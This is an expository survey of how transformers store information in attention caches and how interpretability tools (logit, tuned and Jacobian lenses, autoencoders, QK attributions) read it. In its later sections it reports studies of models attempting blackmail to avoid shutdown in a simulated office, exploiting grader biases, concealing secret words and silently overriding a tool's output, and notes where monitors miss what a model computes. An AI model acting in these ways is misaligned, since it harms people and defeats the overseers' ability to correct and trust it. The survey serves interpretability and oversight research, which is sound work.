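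The outer-product rule allows the value to come from an independent source, and some synapses in the hippocampus may come closer to working this way. In behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity, connections from area CA3 to area CA1 strengthen whether or not the CA1 neurons fire in response, and a separate input from the entorhinal cortex controls the change. Irie and Gershman map CA3 activity to the key and query, and the entorhinal input to the value.

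## What a transformer writes into its attention cache

Above the first layer, a transformer computes each column of its attention cache from a residual stream that already contains information from earlier tokens. A column can therefore hold much more than its own token, including conclusions that the text never states. This complicates inspection, even though the separate columns seem easier to inspect than the single matrix of linear attention because anyone looking for the nurse's name can go straight to column 7.

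### Whether the cache is a separate store

Qasim and colleagues argue that the cache is redundant. In the models they studied, the key and value for position $p$ at layer $\ell$ are

$$k_p^{(\ell)} = R_p\,W_\ell^K\,\mathrm{norm}(x_p^{(\ell)}), \qquad v_p^{(\ell)} = W_\ell^V\,\mathrm{norm}(x_p^{(\ell)})$$

where $x_p^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales it, and $R_p$ is a rotation that depends only on the position. Training fixed the weights, so anyone who has the residual stream can compute the key and value exactly.

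Qasim and colleagues compared recomputed keys and values with cached ones in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In five models, they were identical to the last bit. In Gemma 3-4B, the values matched, but the keys differed in the 29 of its 34 layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. The researchers explain that these layers rotate each key by its position within the window. Each of the six models, including Gemma, produced the same 30 tokens with a cache as it did when reprocessing the whole text at every step without one.

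In another test, they ran a small model on two questions, first about Australia's capital and then about the language of France. They replaced the second run's residual stream at one layer with the first run's and let the model finish. Whichever layer they chose, the model output "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as in the first run. This had to happen because the layers above the replacement received the same input as in the first run.

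The argument requires the residual stream at every past position and layer, which a running model doesn't keep. The cache adds no information to a complete record of the run, but it is a separate source of information for someone inspecting a running model.

Keeping that complete record would usually take more memory than the cache does. For Gemma 3-4B, 34 residual vectors of 5 KB each take 170 KB per token, compared with 136 KB for the keys and values. Storing the residual vectors instead would save memory for only one of the six models, Qwen3-0.6B.

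Qasim and colleagues get their figure of 5 KB by storing a single vector per token for all layers. But one residual vector gives the keys and values of only one layer. To get those of the next layer, the model has to run attention over all earlier positions and then the feed-forward part, and repeat this for each layer above. A vector that serves every layer must come from the bottom, where it encodes little more than the token itself, so recomputing from it amounts to rerunning the prompt, and the prototype does recompute everything. They report that recomputation takes as little as a fifth of the time needed to read the cache, but this covers only the projection from residual vectors that are already available.

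Some models also compute a layer's keys and values from another layer's residual stream. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (WeChat AI Team, 2026) describes models in which the last third of the layers compute their keys and values from the residual streams of the first third. The cache is still redundant in the same sense, but reconstructing it requires starting from the right layer.

### Caches that no text produced

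The redundancy argument assumes that the model computed its cache from a text. *Cartridges* (2025) describes how to train a cache instead. With the model's weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts the keys and values directly until a short cache can stand in for a long document. Training starts from the real cache of the document's first tokens, because random starting values had made earlier attempts unstable.

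The model writes questions and answers about parts of the document to use as training material. Training then reduces the difference between the model's predictions with that part of the document in its prompt and its predictions with only the trained cache (*Cartridges at Scale*, 2026). The finished cache has 10 to 100 times fewer columns than the document has tokens.

No residual stream produced these columns. At a single layer, the fixed weights might turn some vector into a given trained key and value, but the vectors at successive layers need not fit together as those of a real token would. So the slow weights and the text no longer determine the state. Two conversations with the same visible text can have different states if only one of them started with a trained cache. Rerunning the visible text would not reproduce the state of the conversation that started with the trained cache,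 and SipIt may find no tokens that match it.

*Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) reports that the keys barely change during training, while the values change a great deal. So training seems to keep the keys close to those computed from the document's opening tokens and to rewrite the information stored in the values. A query could match a column as if it belonged to the first sentence and receive information from the last chapter. Any long context somewhat disturbs answers to questions unrelated to the document, but *Cartridges++* (2026) found that trained caches disturb them more than ordinary ones do.

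A model can also receive its cache from another model, which is known as cache-to-cache communication. The receiving model has then never processed the source text. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest version, copying caches between related models without any translation. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 240 questions fell from 84.2 to 76.2 per cent when it used the cache of its base version, even though its first generated tokens stayed the same. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 72.5 to 82.9 per cent with the cache of the earlier Qwen3.6-27B. An inspector would need both the model that wrote the cache and the one that reads it to reproduce either state.

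### How a later token finds the right column

A name in an ordinary cache is useful only if a later query can find it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in short stories. For example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the model then has to say what Carla believes is in her container.

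Llama-3-70B-Instruct gives every character, container and drink a code for the order in which it appeared. Copies of the codes for Carla and her container go into the residual stream of "coffee", next to the drink's own order code. When the question names Carla and the container, the last token also receives copies of their codes, which produce a query that matches the key at "coffee". This first lookup retrieves only the drink's order code, meaning roughly "the second drink". A second lookup uses that code to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback.

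The evidence comes from patching the last token's residual stream between two stories. The original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The other story has different drinks, and the right answer is the first one, "tea". When the researchers transplanted the vector from the other story into the original above layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they did this at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers, the vector contained a reference to the first drink, and the model used it to fetch the first drink of the original story.

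Through much of the model's layers, the answer is in the cache and the last token's residual stream has only a reference to it. Searching that stream for the word "coffee" at layer 40 would probably fail, even though the model is about to answer correctly.

Prakash and colleagues used stories with only two characters, while *Mixing Mechanisms* tests longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It uses pairs of prompts designed so that transplanting a vector would lead to a different answer under each of the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. With 20 groups in a list, position determined the answer at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the others fell on neighbouring groups, as if the order code had become less precise. A model that combined all three mechanisms agreed with the language models'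 predicted probabilities 95 per cent of the time. In a long staff list, the column for "Marta" would therefore need to hold more than one kind of address.

### Conclusions in later columns

Looking up a name only requires finding the right column. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) studied prompts in which the model must also apply a rule to a fact. In the basic example, an agent may cancel an order only if its status is "pending" and must refuse if it is "shipped". The full prompt that Li prints has the same structure. It states an account's role and a rule about it, adds thirty irrelevant rules and a refund request, and asks for the next action. If the role changes from verified administrator to suspended user, the agent must escalate the request instead of handling it.

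Li changed the fact after the model had processed the prompt and compared four versions of the cache. Let $m$ be how strongly the model favours the new action over the old one. The recovery of a cache is

$$\frac{m - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

where "stale" is the unchanged cache and "oracle" is the cache from a clean run with the new fact.

| Cache | Columns of the fact | Columns after the fact | Recovery |
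|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | old | old | 0 by definition |
| Field-only | new | old | near 0 |
| Full-downstream | new | recomputed | 1.0 |
| Oracle | new | new | 1 by definition |

Replacing the fact's own columns had almost no effect on the decision in Llama-3.1-8B (recovery of −0.028) or Gemma-2-9B (0.005). Recovery was 0.137 in Mistral-7B, which doesn't fit Li's summary that the fact's columns drive less than 1 per cent of the decision. The recovery of 1.0 from recomputing everything after the fact is less informative. The columns before the fact are the same for the old fact and the new one, so a cache with the new fact and everything after it recomputed is the cache of a clean run.

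The old conclusion survives because the model processed the rules and instructions that follow the fact while the old value was still in place. It attended to that value and stored the results in the keys and values of those later tokens. Replacing the fact does not update these keys and values. The last token reads mainly from them, so the model acts as if the order were still pending.

A few positions accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Transplanting the eight most influential later columns from the clean run recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random ones recovered at most 0.035. In the example Li examined, the influential columns belonged to the punctuation at the end of a rule and to the closing instructions. On a different version of the task, the conclusion was much less concentrated in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random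 columns recovered 0.48 and 0.53 respectively, against about 0.95 for the best eight.

Li tested whether these columns contain only a copy of the fact by keeping the fact identical and changing one word in the rule so that it required the opposite action. Transplanting the later columns again transferred the whole decision, with recovery between 0.998 and 1.009, while transplanting the column of the changed word had no effect. This rules out a copy of the fact alone, but the later columns could still contain a copy of the changed word, which the model combines with the fact at the end.

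Another experiment is evidence against that reading. For each conclusion, Li averaged the residual streams at one of these later positions, then took the difference between the averages. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B along this direction recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision in a scenario that wasn't used to compute the direction, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. A direction that works across scenarios is unlikely to be a copy of one rule's wording. But the effect was only 0.10 in Gemma, 0.07 in Mistral and near zero in Qwen3-8B, so the support is uneven.

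In a test with a false conclusion, Li put later columns from an opposite run into a cache whose fact still supported the original action. The model followed the transplanted columns, with recovery between 0.98 and 1.02. The test is close to the field-only test in reverse, since both combine a fact from one run with later columns from another. It also showed that a handful of columns was enough to change the decision in most cases.

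Li also found that the conclusion appears at the later positions before the preference for an action settles at the last token. "Before" here means at a lower layer, because all positions pass through each layer together during prefill. A linear probe could detect the conclusion 31 to 39 per cent of the way up the stack, while the last token's preference, measured with the logit lens, reached its final direction only at 73 to 77 per cent. Li's account requires this order, though part of the gap may come from using two different instruments, because a trained probe can often detect information that the logit lens misses.

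Many components help write the conclusion, but few read it. Patching just 12 attention heads in the later layers recovered between 0.72 and 0.82 of the decision across four model families, while patching 12 random heads recovered almost none of it. Li also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature separated the two conclusions perfectly, yet setting it to its opposite value did not change the decision. Setting 30 features together recovered 0.54.

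This applies to conclusions the model must derive. When the question asked for an attribute almost word for word, replacing the fact's own columns recovered between 0.25 and 0.63. The nurse prompt is a lookup of this kind, so changing column 7 from "Marta" to "Peter" should have a real, though perhaps partial, effect.

### Correcting a fact the model has already read

Software can't easily recompute only the columns with the old conclusion, because they are hard to find. Four columns were enough in Qwen3-8B, but more than 64 were needed in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Choosing columns by how much their keys and values changed doesn't work well either, evidently because the columns that change most are not the ones that matter most for the decision. A method of this kind recomputed 14.5 per cent of the cache and produced a probability of only 0.13 for the correct action on eight tasks.

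Adding a line at the end of the context saying that the account role had just changed and that the new value replaced any earlier one worked much better. It raised the probability of the correct action to 1.00 without changing any existing column. Just stating the new value worked about as well, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and reconsider was less reliable, at 0.81.

Even the field-only edit worked when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). In Qwen3-8B, the edit led to the correct action every time with reasoning and never without it. Each reasoning token computes new queries after the edit, so the model can read the replaced columns and write the new value into its text. Later tokens then store a new conclusion that the final answer can use. In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the edited cache and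 249 with a clean one.

The edit's reliability varies between models. Li also tested it on facts in a long user profile. Combined with reasoning, the edit was correct 92 per cent of the time in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 per cent of the time in one with 14 billion. In Llama-3.1-70B, the same kind of edit recovered 0.55 of the decision even without reasoning. That is far more than in the basic task, possibly because the profile came late in the prompt and few tokens followed it.

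Reading a fact's column to check a model's state can be misleading. After a field-only edit, the column correctly reads "shipped", but the model still cancels the order when run without reasoning.

### Why the old columns can still be useful

Li treats the old conclusion as an error to correct. Zhou and colleagues asked what else depends on the old information, since people may also want to know what was true earlier. In one of their histories, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien. A later update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The creator's current employer is then Pixar, but a question about the earlier records should still get the answer Dark Horse Comics.

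In every condition, the model could no longer attend to the outdated record itself. Depending on the condition, the researchers left the columns after the record unchanged, recomputed them with the record hidden and all positions fixed, or kept their contents and moved them together to close the gap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 600 questions of each kind.

| Model | Question | Later columns unchanged | Recomputed | Moved together |
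|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | earlier | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | earlier | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | earlier | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | current | 86.3 | 93.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | current | 66.3 | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | current | 84.2 | 95.7 | 82.5 |

Recomputing the later columns lowered scores on questions about the past by 20 to 41 points. Moving them had little effect, so the loss came from changing their contents. In 520 of the 600 cases, the old answer still appeared in the remaining text. The model had lost the connection between the answer and the question, which the later columns had stored while the old record was still visible. The same columns interfered with answering questions about the present, at least in the two Qwen models. For Llama, the improvement after recomputing was small enough to be chance.

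Li found a similar effect by processing parts of a prompt separately and joining their caches. In one test, one line specified which setting governed a request, and a later line gave the setting's value. When Llama-3.1-8B processed the lines in separate parts, its decisions matched those from a normal run 46 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the lines were in the same part. A model that processes the lines separately cannot store how they are related in either part's cache.

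A classifier can sometimes detect such a relation from the cache. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on the keys and values of pairs of records to detect when the second record replaced the first. For Qwen3.8-27B, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.862 when the model had processed both records together, but only 0.514 when it had processed them separately. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen replacement scores higher than a randomly chosen non-replacement, so 0.5 is guessing.) A simple measure of the distance between the values also failed, with an AUC of 0.409. An inspector using only that measure could have concluded that the cache held no information about the replacement.

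The later columns don't preserve everything. In another task, one record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changed it to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Hiding the first record made all eight tested models favour the new answer over the old one more strongly, yet six of them gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit, and others gave the right answer but failed to stop. Hiding only the number 12 and leaving "hours" visible restored all 60 answers in every model. Models seem to rely more on the original column for details they must repeat word for word than for conclusions they derive, in line with Li's results for lookup.

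### Columns for tokens without content

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that adding meaningless filler after a question, such as a row of dots, helps some large models answer without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek V3, for example, answered questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" correctly 54 per cent of the time without filler and about 72 per cent of the time with 100 or more filler items. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent.

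Filler tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but it can use the results in its answer only if they are stored in the cache. To test whether they are, Brauer and colleagues paired each of 500 questions with another that added the same number to a different fact. They copied only the cache columns for the 100 filler dots from one run into the other. The donor question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in the receiving run's predictions, and it became the model's answer in 13 per cent of cases.

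The dots therefore carried information specific to the question, but the receiving model could also attend to its own question, whose columns the researchers had left in place. On the systems of equations, the transplant changed 34.7 per cent of the answers but produced the donor's answer only 6.4 per cent of the time, so it more often disrupted the computation than redirected it.

When a question required adding two facts, researchers could read out the first mainly at early dots and the second at later ones. For pairs of questions that differed only in the first fact, transplanting all the filler columns improved the donor answer's rank by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where that fact had often appeared in the readout improved the rank by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 together improved it by 12. In this case, researchers could use the readout to identify where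 an intervention would work.

Training can make such extra columns a permanent part of the model. In *Hidden Decoding at Scale*, each token enters the network as several parallel copies, each with a different starting vector. Only the last copy predicts the next token, but the cache keeps the keys and values of every copy. With four copies, models of 80 billion and 617 billion parameters improved on all nine benchmarks in the comparison. Three quarters of the positions these models process have no visible token of their own, so an inspector can't tell from the transcript what those positions contain.

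### What can be reconstructed and what matters

With images, the cache can hold a great deal of information that an inspector can recover but the model doesn't need. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, studied two models that answer questions about text in photographs. They divided each image into 16 regions, trained a decoder to rebuild the image from one layer's keys and values, and scored each region by how much of it the decoder could reconstruct from that region's cache columns. They then hid one region's columns at a time and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell.

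On 72 test images, the two measures were essentially unrelated. Their correlation, adjusted for attention, texture and position, was −0.01 in Gemma-4-12B and −0.05 in InternVL3.5-8B, and the confidence intervals excluded values above about 0.06. The amount of attention from the question to a region weakly predicted the region's effect on the answer, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.12.

Hiding one region at a time is a noisy test. If several regions hold the same information, removing any one may do nothing, and the effects measured in the two models correlated at only 0.12. Removing several regions at once gives stronger evidence. When Zhou, Jiang and colleagues removed the eight regions that had received the least attention, the log probability in Gemma fell by 0.68. It fell by 3.04 when they removed eight random regions and by 3.20 when they removed the eight most reconstructable ones,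 after the same adjustments. The reconstruction score was therefore no better than chance at predicting which regions the model could do without. Removing the most reconstructable individual image tokens was somewhat less harmful than removing random ones, but only when the researchers removed at least half of the tokens.

The main decoder read the first layer, where keys and values are still fixed projections of the image input, so it mostly recovered that input. In Gemma, decoders for two deeper layers gave the same result. The readouts in the filler experiment targeted only an intermediate value that the model needed for its answer, and they did predict where a transplant would work. A decoder meant to rebuild the whole image also gets credit for reconstructing details the question isn't about, such as walls and sky.

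## What tools that read the residual stream can see

Most tools for inspecting a transformer read the residual stream, but later tokens receive information from earlier ones through cached keys and values. An ordinary model computes those keys and values from the residual stream, so a tool that fully decoded every residual vector would miss nothing in the cache. Actual tools recover only part of the information in a vector, usually at one layer or a band of layers, and their users have to choose which positions to read.

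### Three lenses

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it came from the end:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final rescaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens assumes that a direction represents the same word at layer $\ell$ as it does at the final layer, which is nearly true in the last layers but fails in lower ones. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out that a planet was Mars and then give its colour. The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower ones.

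The tuned lens adds a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction. This makes it good at predicting the next token but poor at showing the model's intermediate steps. On the Mars prompt, it returned "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the layers and mostly skipped "Mars". In the first third of the model, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant vector, which doesn't depend on the input.

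Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made these comparisons in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. This one records how a small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later position $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \underset{t'\ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}, \qquad \text{readout}=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

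Here $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at position $t'$. The researchers averaged over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens to get one square matrix per layer. For Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivative up to the second-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In a question about a spider's legs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely, and in another text it might make "web" more likely. Averaging over many texts dilutes these particular effects but preserves the general tendency to produce the word "spider". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the readout as an expectation over anticipated outputs. It also relates the averaged derivative to the best possible linear readout, with errors that depend on how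 nonlinear the model is and how far its activations are from Gaussian.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the other two did on all six sets, and it still beat them when its average covered only ten sequences. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but a tool for finding intermediate steps doesn't need to do that well.

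Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream for one token, and that token's score depends on how far the residual vector points along it. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many mixtures of these directions can produce the same vector. The researchers therefore look for the mixture closest to the vector that uses at most about 25 directions, all with positive weights. They call the set of all such mixtures the J-space.

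### How the lens takes in later retrieval

A change at position 7 can affect position 47 only through attention, so the derivative has to pass through the cache. For a single attention head, and leaving out rescaling, the equations for queries, keys and values give

$$\frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial x_t}=\alpha_{t',t}\left[W^V+(v_t-y_{t'})\,q_{t'}^{\top}W^K\right]$$

for any later position $t'$. The first term is the effect of changing the value that position $t'$ fetches. The second is the effect of changing the key, which makes the query match it more or less strongly. Both are multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{t',t}$, so a column that no later token attends to adds nothing.

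The Jacobian lens thus captures part of what later tokens retrieve, but only as an average over other texts. If one later token in forty attends to a name with a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it no weight, the average weight is about 0.02. The lens can still register the effect if such retrievals tend to promote the same word. It cannot show that answering the final question in this conversation will require the nurse's name. Since the sequences were 128 tokens long, the average also excludes retrievals from further back.

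Another version held the attention weights fixed, which removes the second term. Its readouts were similar, and the resulting directions sometimes had a larger effect on the model's output.

One experiment shows a word direction stored in the cache before the model uses it. The researchers told a model that a thought might have been implanted in it, added the direction for "lightning" to the tokens of the user's message, and asked what it detected. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where the answer belonged. The researchers then looked for attention heads that copy word directions faithfully from one position to another. Switching off the top 1 per cent of such heads reduced the rate at which the model reported the implanted concept from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

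### Does the model use the words?

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swap the amounts of two word directions in a vector and leave the rest of it unchanged. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never names the animal, but applying the lens to the middle layers gives "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54 per cent of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

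Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at a lower layer than exchanging the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the exchange replaced the intermediate step, and not the answer through a little of "8" contained in the spider direction. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 also reached the top of the readout in that order at successively higher layers.

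A stronger test starts from a direction found without the lens. For each unspoken concept, the researchers averaged the residual vectors from other prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, and exchanging the remainder did so on 28 per cent. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values, so most of its effect depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

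The exchanges work much better for some concepts than for others. When "China" replaces "France", the model gives China's capital, language and continent. The exchanges succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of the 48 trials with number words at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words.

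The model can also use information without the word directions. Given a Spanish passage, it named the language and a famous author who wrote in it. When researchers exchanged the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it answered "French" and "Victor Hugo", but it still continued the passage in Spanish. In another task, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the readout. When it was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and exchanging them changed the answer. The model can therefore be counting even when a monitor finds no numbers in the readout.

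The result most directly relevant to safety work comes from a simulated office in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 71 per cent of runs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that this was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and related words, the model mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The directions had therefore been preventing blackmail in a few cases, but in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds.

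### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The basic lens has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues made a second lens for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's vectors just before each word. It handles longer words well but shares some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also extends the Jacobian lens to concepts that span several tokens.

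The readout also lists words without showing which belong together, which is a serious gap when the memory stores pairs. For example, "nurse", "doctor", "Marta" and "Peter" could all rank highly without showing who is the nurse.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something that the lens cannot read. Some readouts in the middle layers also make no sense. Where the lens works, the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The swaps show that this small share matters a lot for reasoning and reports, but the rest includes much that the model needs for ordinary text.

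In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache add a limit that comes from the model itself. They helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that a brain becomes conscious of information when it enters a "workspace" that many specialised systems can read. Recurrent loops between brain regions keep the information there. A transformer has no such loops within a pass. Its layers can imitate a few rounds of recurrence, and it can continue a line of thought by writing tokens and reading them back, but nothing keeps a word active at one position until it is needed at another. Attention has access to all past tokens, so the model can fetch the word instead.

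They also suggested testing memory across a gap. In Anthropic's version, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the word directions contribute to some retrieval over a distance, although the commentary gives no figures.

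### Features and written descriptions

A sparse autoencoder has no fixed word list. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximates each residual vector as

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

with only a few of the weights $a_i$ above zero. The output is a list of active features, which mean nothing to a reader until someone names them, usually by looking for what the texts that activate a feature most have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well can fail when the data change. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write the label from the feature's direction alone, without any example texts.

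Features cover much that the Jacobian lens misses. Even in the layers with the greatest overlap, only about 15 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's features lined up clearly with a few word directions, not counting those that merely predict the next token. Many of the others tracked syntax or details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. But a dictionary can lack a feature for the concept an inspector needs, especially if that concept was rare in the dictionary's training texts.

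Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, receives one residual vector in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Both first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, after which the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. By the end of training, they explain 60 to 80 per cent.

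The descriptions can suggest causes that nobody had thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, when nothing in the text hinted at it. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

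But the descriptions often contain false statements about the text, such as quotations that do not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details, and trusting claims that recur at neighbouring positions more than claims that appear once.

A description can be false even when the reconstruction is good, because the two models could learn a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly less accurate, which is evidence against a code in the wording. But the code could also be in the content. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports on model pairs whose training started from deliberately implausible summaries, such as one saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, these pairs reconstructed vectors almost as well as normal pairs, but more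 than 99 per cent of their statements were still implausible. Normal training starts from sensible summaries, so this finding doesn't make its results worthless, but users cannot tell from the reconstruction score which descriptions to believe.

Another worry is that the verbaliser just guesses from the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with twelve models that had learned to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The prompts contained none of these words, but verbalisers made for the original models still named the right one at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that verbalisers work on lightly retrained versions of the models they were made for, with a noticeable loss only in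 the largest model tested.

Activation oracles answer a specific question about a vector, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. This is convenient, but the oracle can use the question itself to build a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions slightly, scores rose or fell by up to 10 per cent.

The results from all these tools also depend on which layer they read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded it. The output of a verbaliser that read a layer just below the middle included this motive. The output of one that read a layer two-thirds of the way up included individual biases but not the motive.

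### Why a column was read

A description of column 7 might include "Marta", "nurse" and "on duty", but a query that the model computes forty tokens later determines whether any of this affects the answer. If the final question is about the car park, column 7 has the same contents but doesn't affect the answer.

Once the query exists, researchers can trace what it retrieved. Circuit tracing estimates how much each active feature contributed to an output and graphs the result. In one case, Opus 4.6 calculated a sum as 491, then called a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the difference. The graph showed that it had drawn on both numbers, but more strongly on its own earlier result, which it had stored at the tokens of the question.

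It did not show why the query matched those tokens better. Such graphs usually keep the attention weights fixed as they were in that run. Attention then only adds up values in fixed proportions, which makes contributions easy to follow from one position to another. But this means the researcher assumes the weights, so the graph can show that position 47 copied "Marta" from column 7, but not why it attended to column 7 rather than the doctor's column.

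To answer that, one has to break down the attention score itself. Suppose a sparse autoencoder splits the residual vector at the query's position into features $d_i$ with weights $a_i$, and the one at the key's position into features $d_j$ with weights $b_j$. The score is then approximately

$$q_{t'}^{\top}k_t \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; d_i^{\top}(W^Q)^{\top}W^K d_j$$

so each pair of features, one from either side, makes its own contribution. Anthropic researchers published this kind of analysis in 2025 under the name QK attributions.

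Here is how it might look for the nurse, with invented numbers. The first two columns give a feature at the query and a feature at the key, and the remaining columns give the pair's contribution to each score.

| Query feature | Key feature | Score for "Marta" | Score for "Peter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks for a name | is a name | 3 | 3 |
| about the nurse | belongs to the nurse | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | 3 |

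The first pair explains why the model attends to names and not to the weather. The second explains why it picks Marta, whose attention weight is about 400 times Peter's ($e^{9-3} \approx 400$). Marta's score alone would not reveal this difference, because the softmax compares scores, and a contribution that every candidate shares cancels out.

The method cannot account for anything the feature dictionary fails to capture. It also produces many terms, since 50 active features on each side give 2,500 products for every head and every pair of positions. Finally, it can explain a match only once the inspector has the query, and nobody can list in advance all the queries that a conversation might still produce.

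### Reading one position or all of them

Someone monitoring a long conversation could choose to read only the latest position. This takes little compute and is suited to detecting decisions the model is about to make. In the model trained to exploit its grader's biases, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens output at the start of its replies, even for a question like 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the logit lens output.

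The residual stream at the latest position mostly reflects the current topic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of up to 80 words and read the lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words so far appeared in the readout at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words. Their keys and values were still in the cache, so the model could retrieve them to answer a later question. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to activity-silent working memory, in which a cue can bring back an item that has vanished from recordings of neural activity.

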